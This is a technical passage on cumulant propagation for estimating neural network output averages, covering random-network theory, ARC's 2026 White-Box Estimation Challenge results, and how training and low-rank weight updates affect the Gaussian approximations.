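Setting the higher cumulants to zero assumes that groups of more than *K* neurons have no dependence beyond that already present in their smaller subgroups. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), Christiano, Neyman and Xu studied this kind of assumption, which treats quantities as independent until someone points out a reason why they are not. They asked whether there is a general method for estimating quantities by deduction on this basis, and they introduced cumulant propagation for circuits built from additions and multiplications.

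The Alignment Research Center gives an example in *Competing with sampling*. Suppose we estimate that a yes-or-no circuit's average output is 0.5 by treating the inputs to each gate as independent, but the true average is 0.49. Sampling can detect the difference with about 10,000 runs. If the difference arises because several gates reuse the same inputs, an estimator given the resulting correlations can account for it without running the circuit.

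### What independence of the weights provides

In the first layer, the covariance of neurons *i* and *j* is the sum of $W_{ik}W_{jk}$ over the *n* inputs *k*. Each term is typically about 2/*n* in size and has a random sign, so the terms mostly cancel and the sum is about 2/√*n* in size. The variance of a single neuron is a sum of squares, which cannot cancel, so it is about 2. The correlation between two different neurons is therefore about 1/√*n* in size, or 0.06 at width 256. This estimate requires the weights to be independent with mean zero. Two neurons with the same incoming weights would have a correlation of 1 at any width.

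With ρ = 1/16, the first three terms of the covariance formula are 0.0156, 0.0003 and 0.0000001, so the sum of the first two is almost exact. Joint cumulants of several neurons also shrink as their order rises. After the first activation step, any dependence among three different neurons must come from at least two covariances, so their third-order cumulant has a typical size of 1/*n*. Dependence among four neurons requires at least three covariances, which gives a typical size of *n*^(−3/2). Each extra order takes more computation but contributes less, and its contribution falls as the network gets wider.

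Older theory of wide networks uses the same cancellations to describe the annealed average. Radford Neal showed in the 1990s that, for fixed inputs and random weights, the outputs of a network with one hidden layer become jointly Gaussian as the width goes to infinity. Later researchers extended this to deep networks, and Boris Hanin studied the cumulants of their outputs. These results explain how large the quantities in a random network typically are, and hence which terms are small enough to drop, but they do not give an algorithm for estimating the average output of a particular network.

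The layer-by-layer method also has precursors. In 1999, Brendan Frey and Geoffrey Hinton published formulas for the mean and variance of a ReLU's output when its input is Gaussian, and others later added formulas for covariances. Wu and colleagues extended the method to any order and worked out how quickly its error shrinks as the network gets wider.

### Repeated neurons

The argument from small correlations fails when the same neuron appears twice in a cumulant, because a neuron's correlation with itself is 1. The terms of the covariance formula are then 0.25, 0.080, 0.007 and so on, which add up to 0.341. Stopping after the first term would make every neuron's variance 27% too low, however wide the network is. These errors would then spread to the averages, since a neuron's average after ReLU depends on its variance before ReLU.

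Wu and colleagues solve this with power cumulants. They expand powers of the activation function as well as the function itself, so the algorithm can treat the square of a neuron's value as a separate variable. It calculates κ[$X_i^2$, $X_j$], in which each neuron appears only once, and then converts the result to the third-order cumulant in which neuron *i* appears twice. For *K* = 2, the algorithm therefore calculates the exact variance that a Gaussian input would produce, and uses the shortened series only for covariances between different neurons.

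The algorithm needs another adjustment when *K* is odd. With *K* = 1, it would track only the means, but the next layer's means also depend on that layer's variances. Each of those variances is approximately 2/*n* times the sum of the variances in the previous layer, because the squared weights are all positive, so their contributions don't cancel. The algorithm therefore tracks this sum as one extra number. For *K* = 3, it tracks the corresponding sum of fourth-order cumulants in which the neurons come in pairs.

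To test whether these adjustments matter, Wu and colleagues ran the algorithm without them on networks with four hidden layers. The error stopped falling with width, as their theory had predicted. With the adjustments, the mean squared error of the basic algorithm closely followed 1/*n*^*K* at large widths. At small widths, raising *K* sometimes made the estimate worse.

### The theorems

Wu and colleagues prove two theorems about networks of width *n* with a fixed number of layers, polynomial activation functions, and independent Gaussian weights of variance 2/*n*. The target error ε may depend on the width, as long as it shrinks no faster than a fixed power of 1/*n*. As the width grows, the basic algorithm has a mean squared error of order ε² and a running time of order *n*²/ε², the same as sampling. If ε² is at most of order 1/*n*², a factorised version reduces the running time to order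 *n*/ε².

Both running times follow from the choice of *K*. Tracking cumulants up to order *K* takes about *n*^(*K*+1) operations, because the largest table has *n*^*K* entries and multiplying it by a weight matrix takes about *n* operations per entry. The squared error is about 1/*n*^*K*, so *K* is chosen to be the smallest order that is accurate enough. If order *K* − 1 was not accurate enough, ε² is smaller than about 1/*n*^(*K*−1), so *n*^(*K*+1) is at most about *n*²/ε². For *K* of 3 or more, the factorised version stores the largest table in compressed form, with about *n*^(*K*−1) entries, and gives exactly the same answer with a factor of *n* fewer operations.

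The error in these theorems is averaged over random draws of the weights. If the average squared error is ε², up to one network in a hundred could have a squared error of 100ε² or more, and the theorems do not identify which ones. The theorems also do not cover ReLU, because it is not a polynomial. Wu and colleagues believe they could extend the proofs to most ordinary activation functions with more work.

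The theorems assume a constant depth, so they do not bound how quickly the error grows with depth. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error, relative to the variance of a single output, is at most a constant times (*L*/*n*)^*K*, where *L* is the number of hidden layers and the constant depends only on *K*. If so, a network twice as deep would have to be twice as wide to keep the same accuracy. They do not know how to match sampling for very deep random networks, or for networks of fixed width when the required error is very small.

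### Experiments on random networks

Wu and colleagues tested this on ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256, 2 to 12 hidden layers, and *K* from 1 to 4. They found the true average outputs by running each network on 2³⁴ inputs, about 17 billion, and measured errors over all the output neurons of five random networks. They divided the squared error by the variance of a single output, so that sampling with *N* runs gives an error of exactly 1/*N*.

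At width 256, the factorised algorithms outperformed sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and by a factor of 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once *K* reached 4. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads its inputs more evenly than random sampling does, was only 1 to 10 times better than ordinary sampling. Results for two other activation functions, GELU and tanh, were similar to those for ReLU.

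They used the factorised algorithm with *K* = 3 to estimate the chance that a neuron's value exceeds 3 in 205 random networks, which they grouped by how rare the event was. The method can estimate probabilities far below 1/*N* because it calculates the tail from the shape of the distribution. A Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 exceeds 3 about once in 740 draws, and one with standard deviation 0.6 does so about three times in 10 million. Both probabilities are equally easy to calculate once we know the standard deviation.

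Small departures from a Gaussian also matter most in the tail. A third cumulant κ₃ multiplies the Gaussian density at *z* standard deviations by roughly 1 + κ₃(*z*³ − 3*z*)/6. If κ₃ is 0.05, the density increases by 15% at three standard deviations and by over 90% at five. Cumulants that the algorithm drops have the same kind of effect, which may explain why it eventually stopped outperforming other methods for the rarest events.

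### Deeper networks and the 2026 contest

ARC compares its programme to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case and each training step as an inductive step. In its announcement of the White-Box Estimation Challenge, ARC acknowledged that even the base case is incomplete, because its methods break down as networks get deeper. ARC launched the contest with AIcrowd, a machine learning competition host, in May 2026 to find better methods. Entrants receive the weights of random ReLU networks and must estimate the average value of each neuron in the last hidden layer within a fixed budget of arithmetic. They may use any method, including sampling.

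| Round | Width | Hidden layers | Depth ÷ width | Operations allowed per network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 1/32 | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 1/8 | 2.7 × 10¹¹ |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 | 2.2 × 10¹² |

In the warm-up round, the leading entries appear to have been variants of ARC's third-order algorithm, combined with neural networks trained to correct its estimates. For Phase 1, the organisers made the networks four times deeper and increased the budget to match, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026). That budget allows about 65,000 runs of the network. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best Phase 1 methods tended to be variations on sampling. One hybrid entry, described in *A variance/bias budget for deep white-box mean estimation* (2026), used quasi-Monte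 Carlo sampling for the first 31 layers and a mainly analytic calculation for the last. AIcrowd was still re-running the Phase 1 entries on new networks when Phase 2 opened, so the final ranking could change.

Two participants measured the error of cumulant methods at this depth. In *Stabilizing Cumulant Propagation at Depth 32*, Henry (2026) ran ARC's code with *K* = 2 on 40 of the contest's networks and got a mean squared error of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵, about 39 times that of his sampling-based entry. Pepper (2026) got 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ with a similar method in *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations*.

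The factor of 39 overstates the weakness of cumulant propagation, because the order-2 method uses less than 1% of the budget by Pepper's count, enough for only about 500 sampling runs. The score for plain sampling in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) corresponds to an error of about 8 × 10⁻⁵ for that many runs, so the two methods are about equally accurate with the same small amount of arithmetic. Sampling does better overall because it can use the rest of the budget for more runs, which make it more accurate, whereas Pepper found that carrying the full third-order table through 32 layers would take 1.4 to 3.4 times the entire budget. Pepper's own entry carried a much smaller part of the table and added learned corrections, but its error was still about four times that of quasi-Monte Carlo sampling with the same amount of arithmetic.

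The trouble seems to come from errors that build up across layers. When Henry gave the order-2 method the true means and covariances entering the last layer, its error was only 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, about a fiftieth of the full calculation's error. Correcting the means at every layer nearly removed the problem, but correcting only the covariances made the final estimate worse, because the errors in the covariances had partly cancelled those in the means. Pepper likewise found that with the true means and covariances at every layer, the method would outperform sampling by a factor of 4.7. Both participants disclose that AI models did much of the work, including the writing, and Henry added an erratum in August, so the exact figures call for some caution. Still, both sets of measurements indicate that the method is accurate at each step and becomes inaccurate when the steps are chained together.

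In deeper layers, more of the neurons' variation also lies along a few directions, according to AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording* (2026). If *r* directions share all the variance equally, each neuron in the next layer is in effect a weighted sum of *r* quantities instead of *n*, and the typical correlation between neurons is about 1/√*r*. With *r* = 8, that would be 0.35 instead of 0.06, and the terms that the algorithm drops would no longer be tiny. A deep network therefore behaves in some respects like a much narrower one, which fits the conjecture that the error depends on *L*/*n*. ARC is exploring whether to devote more of the computation to the directions with the most variance.

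The organisers said that adding higher orders improves the estimate at first but that the series eventually diverges. They think this divergence matters more at widths around 16 than at 256, and they still expect cumulant methods to beat quasi-Monte Carlo sampling in the long run.

Phase 2, which is open until 17 October 2026, uses wider and shallower networks to give cumulant methods a better chance. The ratio of depth to width is the same as in the four-layer networks on which Wu and colleagues outperformed sampling by a factor of 10 to 100. If their conjecture is right, the accuracy at each order should be similar, but the computation required by the factorised algorithm grows with the square of the depth, so the extra layers could still remove much of the advantage.

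## What training does to the analysis

In deep random networks, cumulant propagation loses accuracy gradually as small errors build up across layers. In a trained network it can fail at a single layer, however wide that layer is. Multiplying by a weight matrix is exact for any weights, so the failure comes from the activation functions, where the algorithm drops the joint cumulants above order *K* and most of the terms that involve correlations between neurons. At random initialisation, dropping them causes little error because each is a sum of many terms with random signs, which mostly cancel.

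Gradient descent changes the weights in a coordinated way, both within and across layers. Terms that used to cancel can then add up, and a few high-order cumulants can become large while most stay small. The Alignment Research Center describes the problem similarly in its companion post, and expects that the algorithm would need extra information, or "advice", about which cumulants to track.

### One direction instead of many

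A small example shows how large a cumulant can become. Let $z_1,\dots,z_n$ be independent standard Gaussian variables, and let

$$f=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2n}}\sum_{j=1}^n s_j\,(z_j^2-1),$$

where each sign $s_j$ is +1 or −1 at random. A network with one hidden layer can compute a sum like this if its activation function squares its input. Each $z_j^2-1$ has mean 0, variance 2 and third cumulant 8, so *f* has mean 0 and variance 1, and its third cumulant is

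$$\frac{8}{(2n)^{3/2}}\sum_{j=1}^n s_j.$$

A sum of *n* random signs is typically about √*n* in size, so the third cumulant is about 2.8/*n*, or 0.011 at *n* = 256. The fourth cumulant is 12/*n*, or 0.047. Both are small enough that *f* is Gaussian for most purposes.

Now suppose training has put all the weight on one direction, so that $f=(z^2-1)/\sqrt2$. The mean is still 0 and the variance still 1, but the third cumulant is 2.8 and the fourth is 12, regardless of the width.

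An algorithm that tracks only means and variances cannot distinguish the two cases. It puts the probability that *f* exceeds 3 at 0.135%, the value for a Gaussian. The true probability is 2.2%, because *f* exceeds 3 whenever $z^2$ exceeds $1+3\sqrt2$, or equivalently when $|z|$ exceeds 2.29. The algorithm also estimates the mean of ReLU(*f*) as 0.399, but the true value is 0.342. About 210 sampling runs would estimate the mean equally accurately, and widening the network does not reduce the algorithm's error.

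Tracking more cumulants doesn't solve the problem, because the corrections assume a distribution close to a Gaussian and this one is too far from it. The fourth-order correction to the mean, −0.017κ₄, lowers the estimate to about 0.2, which is further from the true value than before, and the sixth-order terms then raise it to 1.13. For the tail probability, correcting for the third cumulant happens to give a good estimate of 1.8%, but adding the fourth raises it to 5.8%.

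Giving the algorithm the direction that matters does work. Then *f* is a function of the single variable *z*, and both quantities are one-dimensional integrals that a computer can evaluate to any accuracy.

In practice, one would expect a trained network to contain some structure and a good deal of randomness. Suppose that half the variance of *f* comes from one direction and half from many:

$$f=\frac{z^2-1}{2}+\frac{r}{\sqrt2},$$

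where *r* is a quadratic with random signs over *n* other directions. For any fixed value of *z*, *f* is nearly Gaussian, with mean $(z^2-1)/2$ and variance ½. One can therefore apply the Gaussian formulas for each value of *z* and average the results over *z*. The table compares this with two simpler treatments.

| Treatment | Mean of ReLU(*f*) | Probability that *f* exceeds 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Treat all of *f* as Gaussian | 0.399 | 0.14% |
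| Keep the one direction and drop *r* | 0.242 | 0.8% |
| Keep the one direction and treat *r* as Gaussian | 0.377 | 1.1% |

The last row becomes exact as *n* grows. In this simple case of the proposed split, the structured component is one direction and its coefficient, and the random component affects the answer only through its variance. The example is easier than a trained network because *r* is independent of *z* by construction, which we can't assume about the remainder of a trained network, and because we knew the direction in advance.

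### Lazy training and feature learning

How badly training upsets the analysis depends partly on how far it moves the weights. In lazy training, the weights stay so close to their initial values θ₀ that the output is almost a linear function of the changes Δ:

$$M_{\theta_0+\Delta}(x)\approx M_{\theta_0}(x)+\sum_k \Delta_k\,\frac{\partial M_{\theta_0}(x)}{\partial\theta_k}.$$

In lazy training, the derivatives of the network's output with respect to its weights stay close to those of the random initial network, so the theory of random networks still applies to them. The output can change a lot, but the hidden neurons compute almost the same functions as before. In feature learning, the hidden neurons also change and learn to represent features of the data that help with the task. The scale of the initial weights and the learning rate largely determine whether lazy training or feature learning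 occurs.

A wide network can learn features with only small changes to each weight. At width *n* = 256, a typical weight between two hidden layers is about 0.088 in size. Suppose training changes each one by 1/*n*, or 0.004, which is about 4% of its size. Each neuron sums *n* weighted inputs of size about 1. If the signs of the changes match the signs of the inputs, the neuron's value changes by about *n* × 1/*n* = 1, which is about as large as the value itself. If the changes had random signs, the value would change by only about 1/√*n*, or 0.06. At width 10,000, each weight changes by less than 1% of its size, but changes with matching signs still shift the neuron's value by about 1.

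In lazy training, the changes to these weights are smaller again by a factor of about √*n*, so the value of each hidden neuron changes by about 1/√*n*. The output changes by about 1 because it adds up coordinated changes in *n* neurons.

A coordinated change also affects a whole layer at once. In the simplest case, each neuron *i* gains a term $c_i\,g(x)$, where *g* is the same function of the input for every neuron and $c_i$ is its strength in neuron *i*. If *g* is independent of everything else in the layer, the third-order cumulant of neurons *i*, *j* and *k* grows by

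$$c_i\,c_j\,c_k\,\kappa_3(g).$$

If *g* is the one-direction quadratic and every $c_i$ is ½, this is 0.35, compared with a typical size of about 0.004 in a random network of width 256. All 17 million entries in the table of third-order cumulants are now too large to ignore, and their effects add up if the next weight matrix lines up with the strengths $c_i$. But *n* + 1 numbers, the strengths and κ₃(*g*), describe all the new contributions. So the cumulants that training creates may have a short description even when they are large and numerous, and the proposal depends on this.

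Lazy training is easier to analyse, but the analysis can still fail. One could estimate the average of each derivative at initialisation and add up the effects of all the weight changes. But each layer has *n*² weights, and small errors in the derivatives cancel only if they are unrelated to the changes. They may be related, because training computed the changes from the same random weights. An analysis limited to lazy training would also leave out networks that learn features, which are the ones with structure worth finding.

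### Training on the estimate

In one small experiment, Wu and colleagues used cumulant propagation while training a student network to imitate a random teacher network, a process called distillation. Both were ReLU networks with four hidden layers, of width 16 in the teacher and 8 in the student. The loss was the mean squared difference between their outputs on Gaussian inputs. In mechanistic distillation, gradient descent minimizes a mechanistic estimate of this loss.

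To obtain the estimate, they combined the two networks into one, gave both halves the same input, and propagated means and covariances (*K* = 2). For a teacher output *A* and the matching student output *B*, the loss follows from

$$\mathbb E[(A-B)^2]=(\mathbb E A-\mathbb E B)^2+\mathrm{Var}\,A+\mathrm{Var}\,B-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B).$$

Mechanistic distillation was compared with ordinary stochastic gradient descent on batches of 36 inputs, which takes about as much arithmetic per step. Both methods ran for 256 steps, each with its own tuned learning rate. Mechanistic distillation worked but was slightly less efficient.

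Wu and colleagues suggest that this "may be because" their algorithms have good guarantees only for random networks. The experiment doesn't separate this conjecture from other explanations. One, which they mention, is that sampling errors vary independently from step to step and so tend to average out over training, whereas a mechanistic estimate has a systematic error that can push the weights the same way every time. Another possible explanation is that the networks are very narrow, while the theorems concern large widths.

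The conjecture does fit the way the algorithm handles pairs of different neurons. It keeps only the first term of their covariance series, which is accurate when the neurons are weakly correlated. But as training brings a student neuron closer to a teacher neuron, the two become strongly correlated. Suppose they match perfectly and their inputs are standard Gaussians. After ReLU, the algorithm correctly computes the variance of each as 0.341, but it estimates their covariance as 0.25. It therefore estimates the mean squared difference between two identical neurons as 2 × 0.341 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.18 instead of zero. This error grows as training succeeds. It is unclear how much of the shortfall the error explains, because the student has only half as many neurons as the teacher and cannot match them all.

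### Trained networks that stay nearly Gaussian

Some trained networks are much easier to analyze. *Decomposing neural networks as mappings of correlation functions* (Fischer, René and colleagues, 2022) derives sufficient conditions for the hidden layers of a wide network to remain close to Gaussian after training. The conditions are that the weights keep their usual size of about 1/√*n* and that the neurons within a layer stay nearly uncorrelated. These conditions allow the weights to move much further than lazy training does, but they rule out a strong shared term like $c_i\,g(x)$. A network that doesn't meet them may still be close to Gaussian.

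The first test used a task with inputs in a plane, drawn from four Gaussian clusters, where diagonally opposite clusters have the same label. The method propagated the mean and covariance of each cluster separately, then combined the results to predict the distribution of the output. Across 50 trained ReLU networks, which averaged 97.0% accuracy when the maximum possible was 97.5%, the predictions were less accurate than for random networks and got worse with depth, but the increase in error was modest.

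Treating the clusters separately matters because when a classifier has learned to output +1 for one class and −1 for the other, its overall output is far from Gaussian. If the two classes are equally common, the mean after ReLU is 0.5, but a single Gaussian with the output's mean and variance gives 0.399. Within each cluster, however, the output can be nearly Gaussian. Knowing the clusters helps in the same way as knowing the direction *z* in the quadratic example, and Fischer and colleagues had this information from the start.

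They also trained networks on the propagated estimate of the loss, which uses only the mean and covariance of the inputs in each class. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, ordinary training reached an accuracy of about 94%, and training on the estimate did 3.3 percentage points worse. Ordinary training on artificial images, drawn from Gaussians with the same means and covariances as the real ones, did 2.4 points worse. This suggests that most of the drop in accuracy came from reducing the images to their means and covariances, and only 0.9 points from approximating the hidden layers.

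On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, training on the estimate reached 37.6% accuracy, compared with 34.8% for ordinary training. Fischer and colleagues think this may be because the estimate used means and covariances from all 50,000 training images, while ordinary training processed them in batches of 100. Both scores are far below what other kinds of network achieve.

This is good evidence that mechanistic training can work, but weaker evidence that the approximation describes trained networks in general. Training on the estimate favours weights for which the estimate gives a low loss, and it cannot use patterns in the data that means and covariances leave out. Fischer and colleagues demonstrated the second limitation with two classes that had the same mean and covariance. Ordinary training reached about 96% accuracy, while training on means and covariances did no better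 than chance. Adding the inputs' third-order cumulants to the first-layer calculation nearly closed the gap, but they knew which cumulants to add because they had designed the task.

Wright, Nakahira and Moura (2024), in *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks*, tested their method on a convolutional network that had gone through ordinary training on MNIST. They picked a test image at random, added Gaussian noise with a random covariance matrix, and compared the propagated mean and variance of each of the ten outputs with the values from 75,000 sampled inputs. They repeated this 200 times. On average, the ratio of sampled to propagated mean was between 0.999 and 1.001, and the ratio for variances was between 1.001 and 1.009. The method was about as accurate as on random networks of four and eight layers, where the variance ratios were between 1.007 and 1.016.

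These impressive figures come from trials that each used noisy copies of a single image as inputs. Many ReLUs may stay on or stay off for almost all such inputs, and the network would then be close to linear over that range. A linear network turns Gaussian inputs into Gaussian outputs whatever its weights are, so the result may reflect the inputs more than what training did to the weights.

A theorem in *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* (Kuang and Lin, 2026) supports this reading. The paper's method treats every layer as Gaussian and calculates all the covariances exactly, which would remove the error for matching neurons in the distillation experiment. For any fixed weights, random or trained, and sufficiently smooth activation functions, the method's error shrinks with the square of the input variance, so a tenth of the variance gives about a hundredth of the error.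 The error from linearising the network generally shrinks only in proportion to the variance. However, the theorem requires inputs concentrated around one point, while the inputs in Wu and colleagues' estimation problem have variance 1 in every direction.

Kuang and Lin also tested the method on 36 networks, some of them trained, each with a small, a medium and a large input variance. They measured how far each estimated distribution was from a Gaussian with the true mean and covariance. At the large input variance, the median error of linearisation was 340 times that of their method, and the median errors of two methods that propagate a few chosen points were 33 and 2,000 times that of their method. These medians combine trained and random networks, and they show how accurate the method is relative to other methods, not whether it is accurate enough for a given use. Kuang and Lin also trained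 Bayesian networks, which have a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value, on 11 standard regression datasets. They report results an order of magnitude more accurate than an earlier method's, but those tests average over the weights for a fixed input, not over inputs.

They give their own example of the method failing. A hidden neuron is 0 or 2 with equal probability, and the next neuron outputs a large number α if this value exceeds 3, so the output is always zero. The method replaces the hidden neuron with a Gaussian of mean 1 and variance 1, which exceeds 3 with a probability of 2.3%, so it estimates an average output of 0.023α. The Gaussian estimate of the tail was much too low in the one-direction example, but here it gives a positive probability to a dangerous output that never occurs, and the error grows without limit as α increases.

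Gabriel Wu (2025), in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, reports that training a small recurrent network on a mechanistic estimate of its accuracy on a simple algorithmic problem often led to higher accuracy than training on cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers. Accuracy is hard to train on directly because a tiny change to the weights usually leaves every answer the same, so the gradient is zero. The estimate has a useful gradient. The estimator uses mixtures of Gaussians, which, unlike a single Gaussian, can describe separate clusters.

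All of these tests concern means, variances, overall output distributions or accuracy, which depend mostly on common inputs. The probabilities of rare events are harder to estimate, even before training. When Wu and colleagues used a Gaussian to estimate tail probabilities in random networks, most of the error came from ignoring the higher cumulants, so it made little difference whether the Gaussian's mean and variance came from sampling or from propagation. Training can make those cumulants much larger. In the one-direction example, the Gaussian estimate of the mean after ReLU was only 17% too high, but the estimated probability of exceeding 3 was too low by a factor of 16. For a threshold of 6, the estimate was one in a billion, while the true probability was about one in 500.

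## Initial weights plus the change made by training

The most literal way to split a trained weight matrix is *W* = *W*₀ + Δ*W*, where *W*₀ is the matrix drawn at initialisation and Δ*W* is the change made by training. Anyone who trains a network can save *W*₀, or just the random seed that produced it, and find Δ*W* by subtraction. *W*₀ comes from a known distribution, and Δ*W* contains all the selection made by training.

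The update Δ*W* often has a short description, at least early in training or on simple tasks. But training computes Δ*W* from the initial weights *W*₀, so once we know Δ*W*, *W*₀ generally no longer has the distribution it was drawn from.

### Why updates can have low rank

If a layer multiplies its input $h$ by $W$ to give $z = Wh$, the weight $W_{ij}$ affects the loss only through $z_i$, where it multiplies $h_j$. The derivative of the loss with respect to $W_{ij}$ is therefore $\delta_i h_j$, where $\delta_i$ is the derivative with respect to $z_i$. The gradient for one example is the outer product $\delta h^\top$, the matrix containing every product of an entry of $\delta$ and an entry of $h$. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of outer products that add up to it, so this gradient has rank one.

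With learning rate η and a batch of *B* examples, one step of gradient descent changes the weights by

$$\Delta W=-\frac{\eta}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\delta_b h_b^\top,$$

which has rank at most *B*. After *T* steps the rank is at most *BT*. Writing down an *n* × *n* matrix of rank *r* takes about 2*nr* numbers instead of *n*². At width 256 with batches of 36, the update after three steps has rank at most 108 and takes about 55,000 numbers instead of 65,536. After eight steps the bound is 288, which exceeds the width and so says nothing.

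The number of examples therefore explains the low rank of Δ*W* only at the very start of training. For Δ*W* to stay low-rank for longer, the outer products from different examples have to share a few directions.

### A single step

Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, showed that they do share one at the first step, in a network with one hidden layer. The inputs are Gaussian, and the labels *y* come from a target function plus noise. The number of examples *m*, the input dimension *d* and the width *n* all grow in proportion. The network's output starts close to zero, so the error on each example is about *y*, and the weights going into neuron *i* change in proportion to

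$$a_i\cdot\frac1m\sum_{b=1}^m y_b\,\phi'(w_i\cdot x_b)\,x_b,$$

where $a_i$ is the neuron's output weight and φ′ is the slope of the activation function. Now replace φ′ by its average value μ. The expression becomes $\mu a_i v$, where $v=\frac1m\sum_b y_b x_b$ is the same vector for every neuron, so the whole update is the outer product of *a* and *v*. What this leaves out varies between neurons with almost no common pattern. Ba and colleagues prove that its largest singular value, the most it can stretch any input, is smaller than the gradient's by a factor of about √*m*, ignoring logarithms.

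The vector *v* measures how each input coordinate correlates with the label, so it captures the linear part of the target function. If the target has no linear part, as with $z^3-3z$ for a Gaussian *z*, then *v* is only noise. If the target depends on several directions, *v* combines their linear parts into a single direction.

Even one such direction can change what the network can learn. Ba and colleagues took one gradient step on the first layer and then fitted the output weights to new data. With a random first layer and a number of examples proportional to the input dimension, this fit does no better than the best linear function of the input. A small step, for which the update's largest singular value is comparable to that of *W*₀, improves the fit, but it still does no better than the best linear function. A step √*n* times larger makes the sum of squared changes comparable to the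 sum of squared weights, and the network can then outperform the best linear function for some targets. In one example, where the target and the activation function have the same S-shape, the error falls in proportion to *d*/*m*.

Ba and colleagues prove that, after any fixed number of small training steps, one can predict the test error by replacing the hidden layer with a linear function plus independent Gaussian noise. The weights are no longer independent after training, but the result still holds because the neurons remain almost uncorrelated. In their experiments, the replacement sometimes failed after longer training.

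### A split that works after one large step

Cui, Pesce and colleagues (2024) use a split close to the proposed one in *Asymptotics of feature learning in two-layer networks after one gradient-step*. They write the weights after one large gradient step as the sum of *W*₀, a rank-one spike and the rest of the update. They keep the spike and replace the other two terms with a single independent random matrix of slightly larger variance.

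One of their examples has 2,000 inputs, 2,000 neurons, and tanh as both activation function and target. If the step uses 5,000 training examples, their formulas give the spike a correlation of 0.84 with the direction the target depends on. Each neuron then receives 1.10κ plus a Gaussian term of variance 1.10, where κ, the component of the input along the spike, is a standard Gaussian. Before the step, what each neuron receives has variance 1, and two neurons typically have a correlation of about 0.02. Afterwards, every pair has a correlation of about 0.52, so cumulant propagation would drop terms that are no longer small.

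For a fixed value of κ, however, the shared term is a constant and the neurons are again nearly uncorrelated. Cui and colleagues therefore apply Gaussian formulas for each value of κ and average the results, as in the earlier example with one quadratic direction. Their predictions closely match the test errors of real networks with several common activation functions.

They acknowledge that the replacement ignores possible structure in how the rows of the leftover update vary together. Their derivation also uses the replica method, a technique from physics that is not fully rigorous. Test error for typical networks is also easier to estimate than the average output of one particular network, where small errors matter more.

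### More steps and less convenient data

Even the first training step has more complicated effects when it is larger. In *A Theory of Non-Linear Feature Learning with One Gradient Step*, Moniri, Lee and colleagues (2023) let the learning rate grow with the number of examples. They found that the hidden layer's outputs then contain several spikes, each of which corresponds to a particular polynomial feature.

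Moniri and Hassani (2026), in *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks*, extended the analysis of the weights to two steps. If the step sizes grow like $n^{\alpha_1}$ and $n^{\alpha_2}$, with both exponents below ½, the second step can add up to

$$\left\lfloor\frac{\alpha_2}{1/2-\alpha_1}\right\rfloor$$

new directions. With exponents of 0.3 and 0.4 this is two, though a tanh activation function eliminates one of them by symmetry. In a simulation with 20,000 neurons, the first step produced one outlying singular value and the second step produced another, as the theory predicts.

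Whether the new direction is useful depends on whether the second step reuses the first step's examples. The target in the simulation was $z^3-3z$, which the first step cannot detect. When the second step reused the same examples, the second outlier aligned with the target direction. When it used new examples, neither outlier aligned with that direction. Moniri and Hassani prove that two steps on separate batches never find a direction in which the target has no linear part. The structured component therefore depends on how the data is fed in, as well as on the task.

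Their theorem shows that the remainder after subtracting *W*₀ and the spikes becomes negligible as the width grows, though this can happen very slowly. The second gradient has an error of about 1/√*n*, which becomes $n^{-0.1}$ when multiplied by a step of size $n^{0.4}$. At 20,000 neurons that is still 0.37, compared with about 2.2 for the largest singular value of *W*₀. Constant factors could make the actual error smaller or larger, but $n^{-0.1}$ is far from the 1/*n* accuracy at which cumulant propagation outperforms sampling.

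Real inputs also tend to vary much more in some directions than in others. *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them* (Sonthalia, Murray and Montúfar, 2025) proves that when one direction dominates the inputs strongly enough, the gradient can have two main terms instead of one. The first points along the correlation between the inputs and the network's errors, and the second along the dominant input direction. ReLU strengthens the second relative to the first. Low-rank structure in Δ*W* may therefore reflect the inputs more than the task.

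The gradient can have low rank at the first training step but not at the next. *When do spectral gradient updates help in deep learning?* (2025) analyses a regression problem on random features using nuclear rank, a continuous measure of how many directions matter in a matrix. When the weights start at zero, the nuclear rank of the first gradient is below a fixed constant, but after one step it grows with the dimension.

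### Recurrent networks trained to completion

These theorems cover one or two steps, but experiments can measure Δ*W* at the end of training. Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2020), in *The interplay between randomness and structure during learning in RNNs*, did this for recurrent networks, in which the neurons feed back into one another through a single weight matrix. The networks had 256 neurons and learned three tasks from neuroscience:

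- Remember the sign of the most recent pulse on each of two input channels.
- Receive two noisy signals and a cue, and report whether the signal that the cue points to was positive or negative on average.
- Receive two pulses separated by a delay, and report which was larger.

Schuessler and colleagues drew the entries of *W*₀ from a Gaussian with variance *g*²/256, so *g* sets the strength of the initial connections. They trained with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that rescales the step for each weight separately. This rescaling can turn a rank-one gradient into a full-rank update, so Δ*W* need not have low rank.

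The change made by training, Δ*W*, still had low rank. To test this, the researchers kept only the *R* largest singular values of Δ*W*, left *W*₀ unchanged, and ran the network again. With no initial connections (*g* = 0), the loss dropped to zero at ranks 2, 4 and 6 for the three tasks. With random initial connections, it came close to zero before rank 10. A rank-10 matrix of this size can be stored as about 5,000 numbers, less than a tenth as many as the full matrix.

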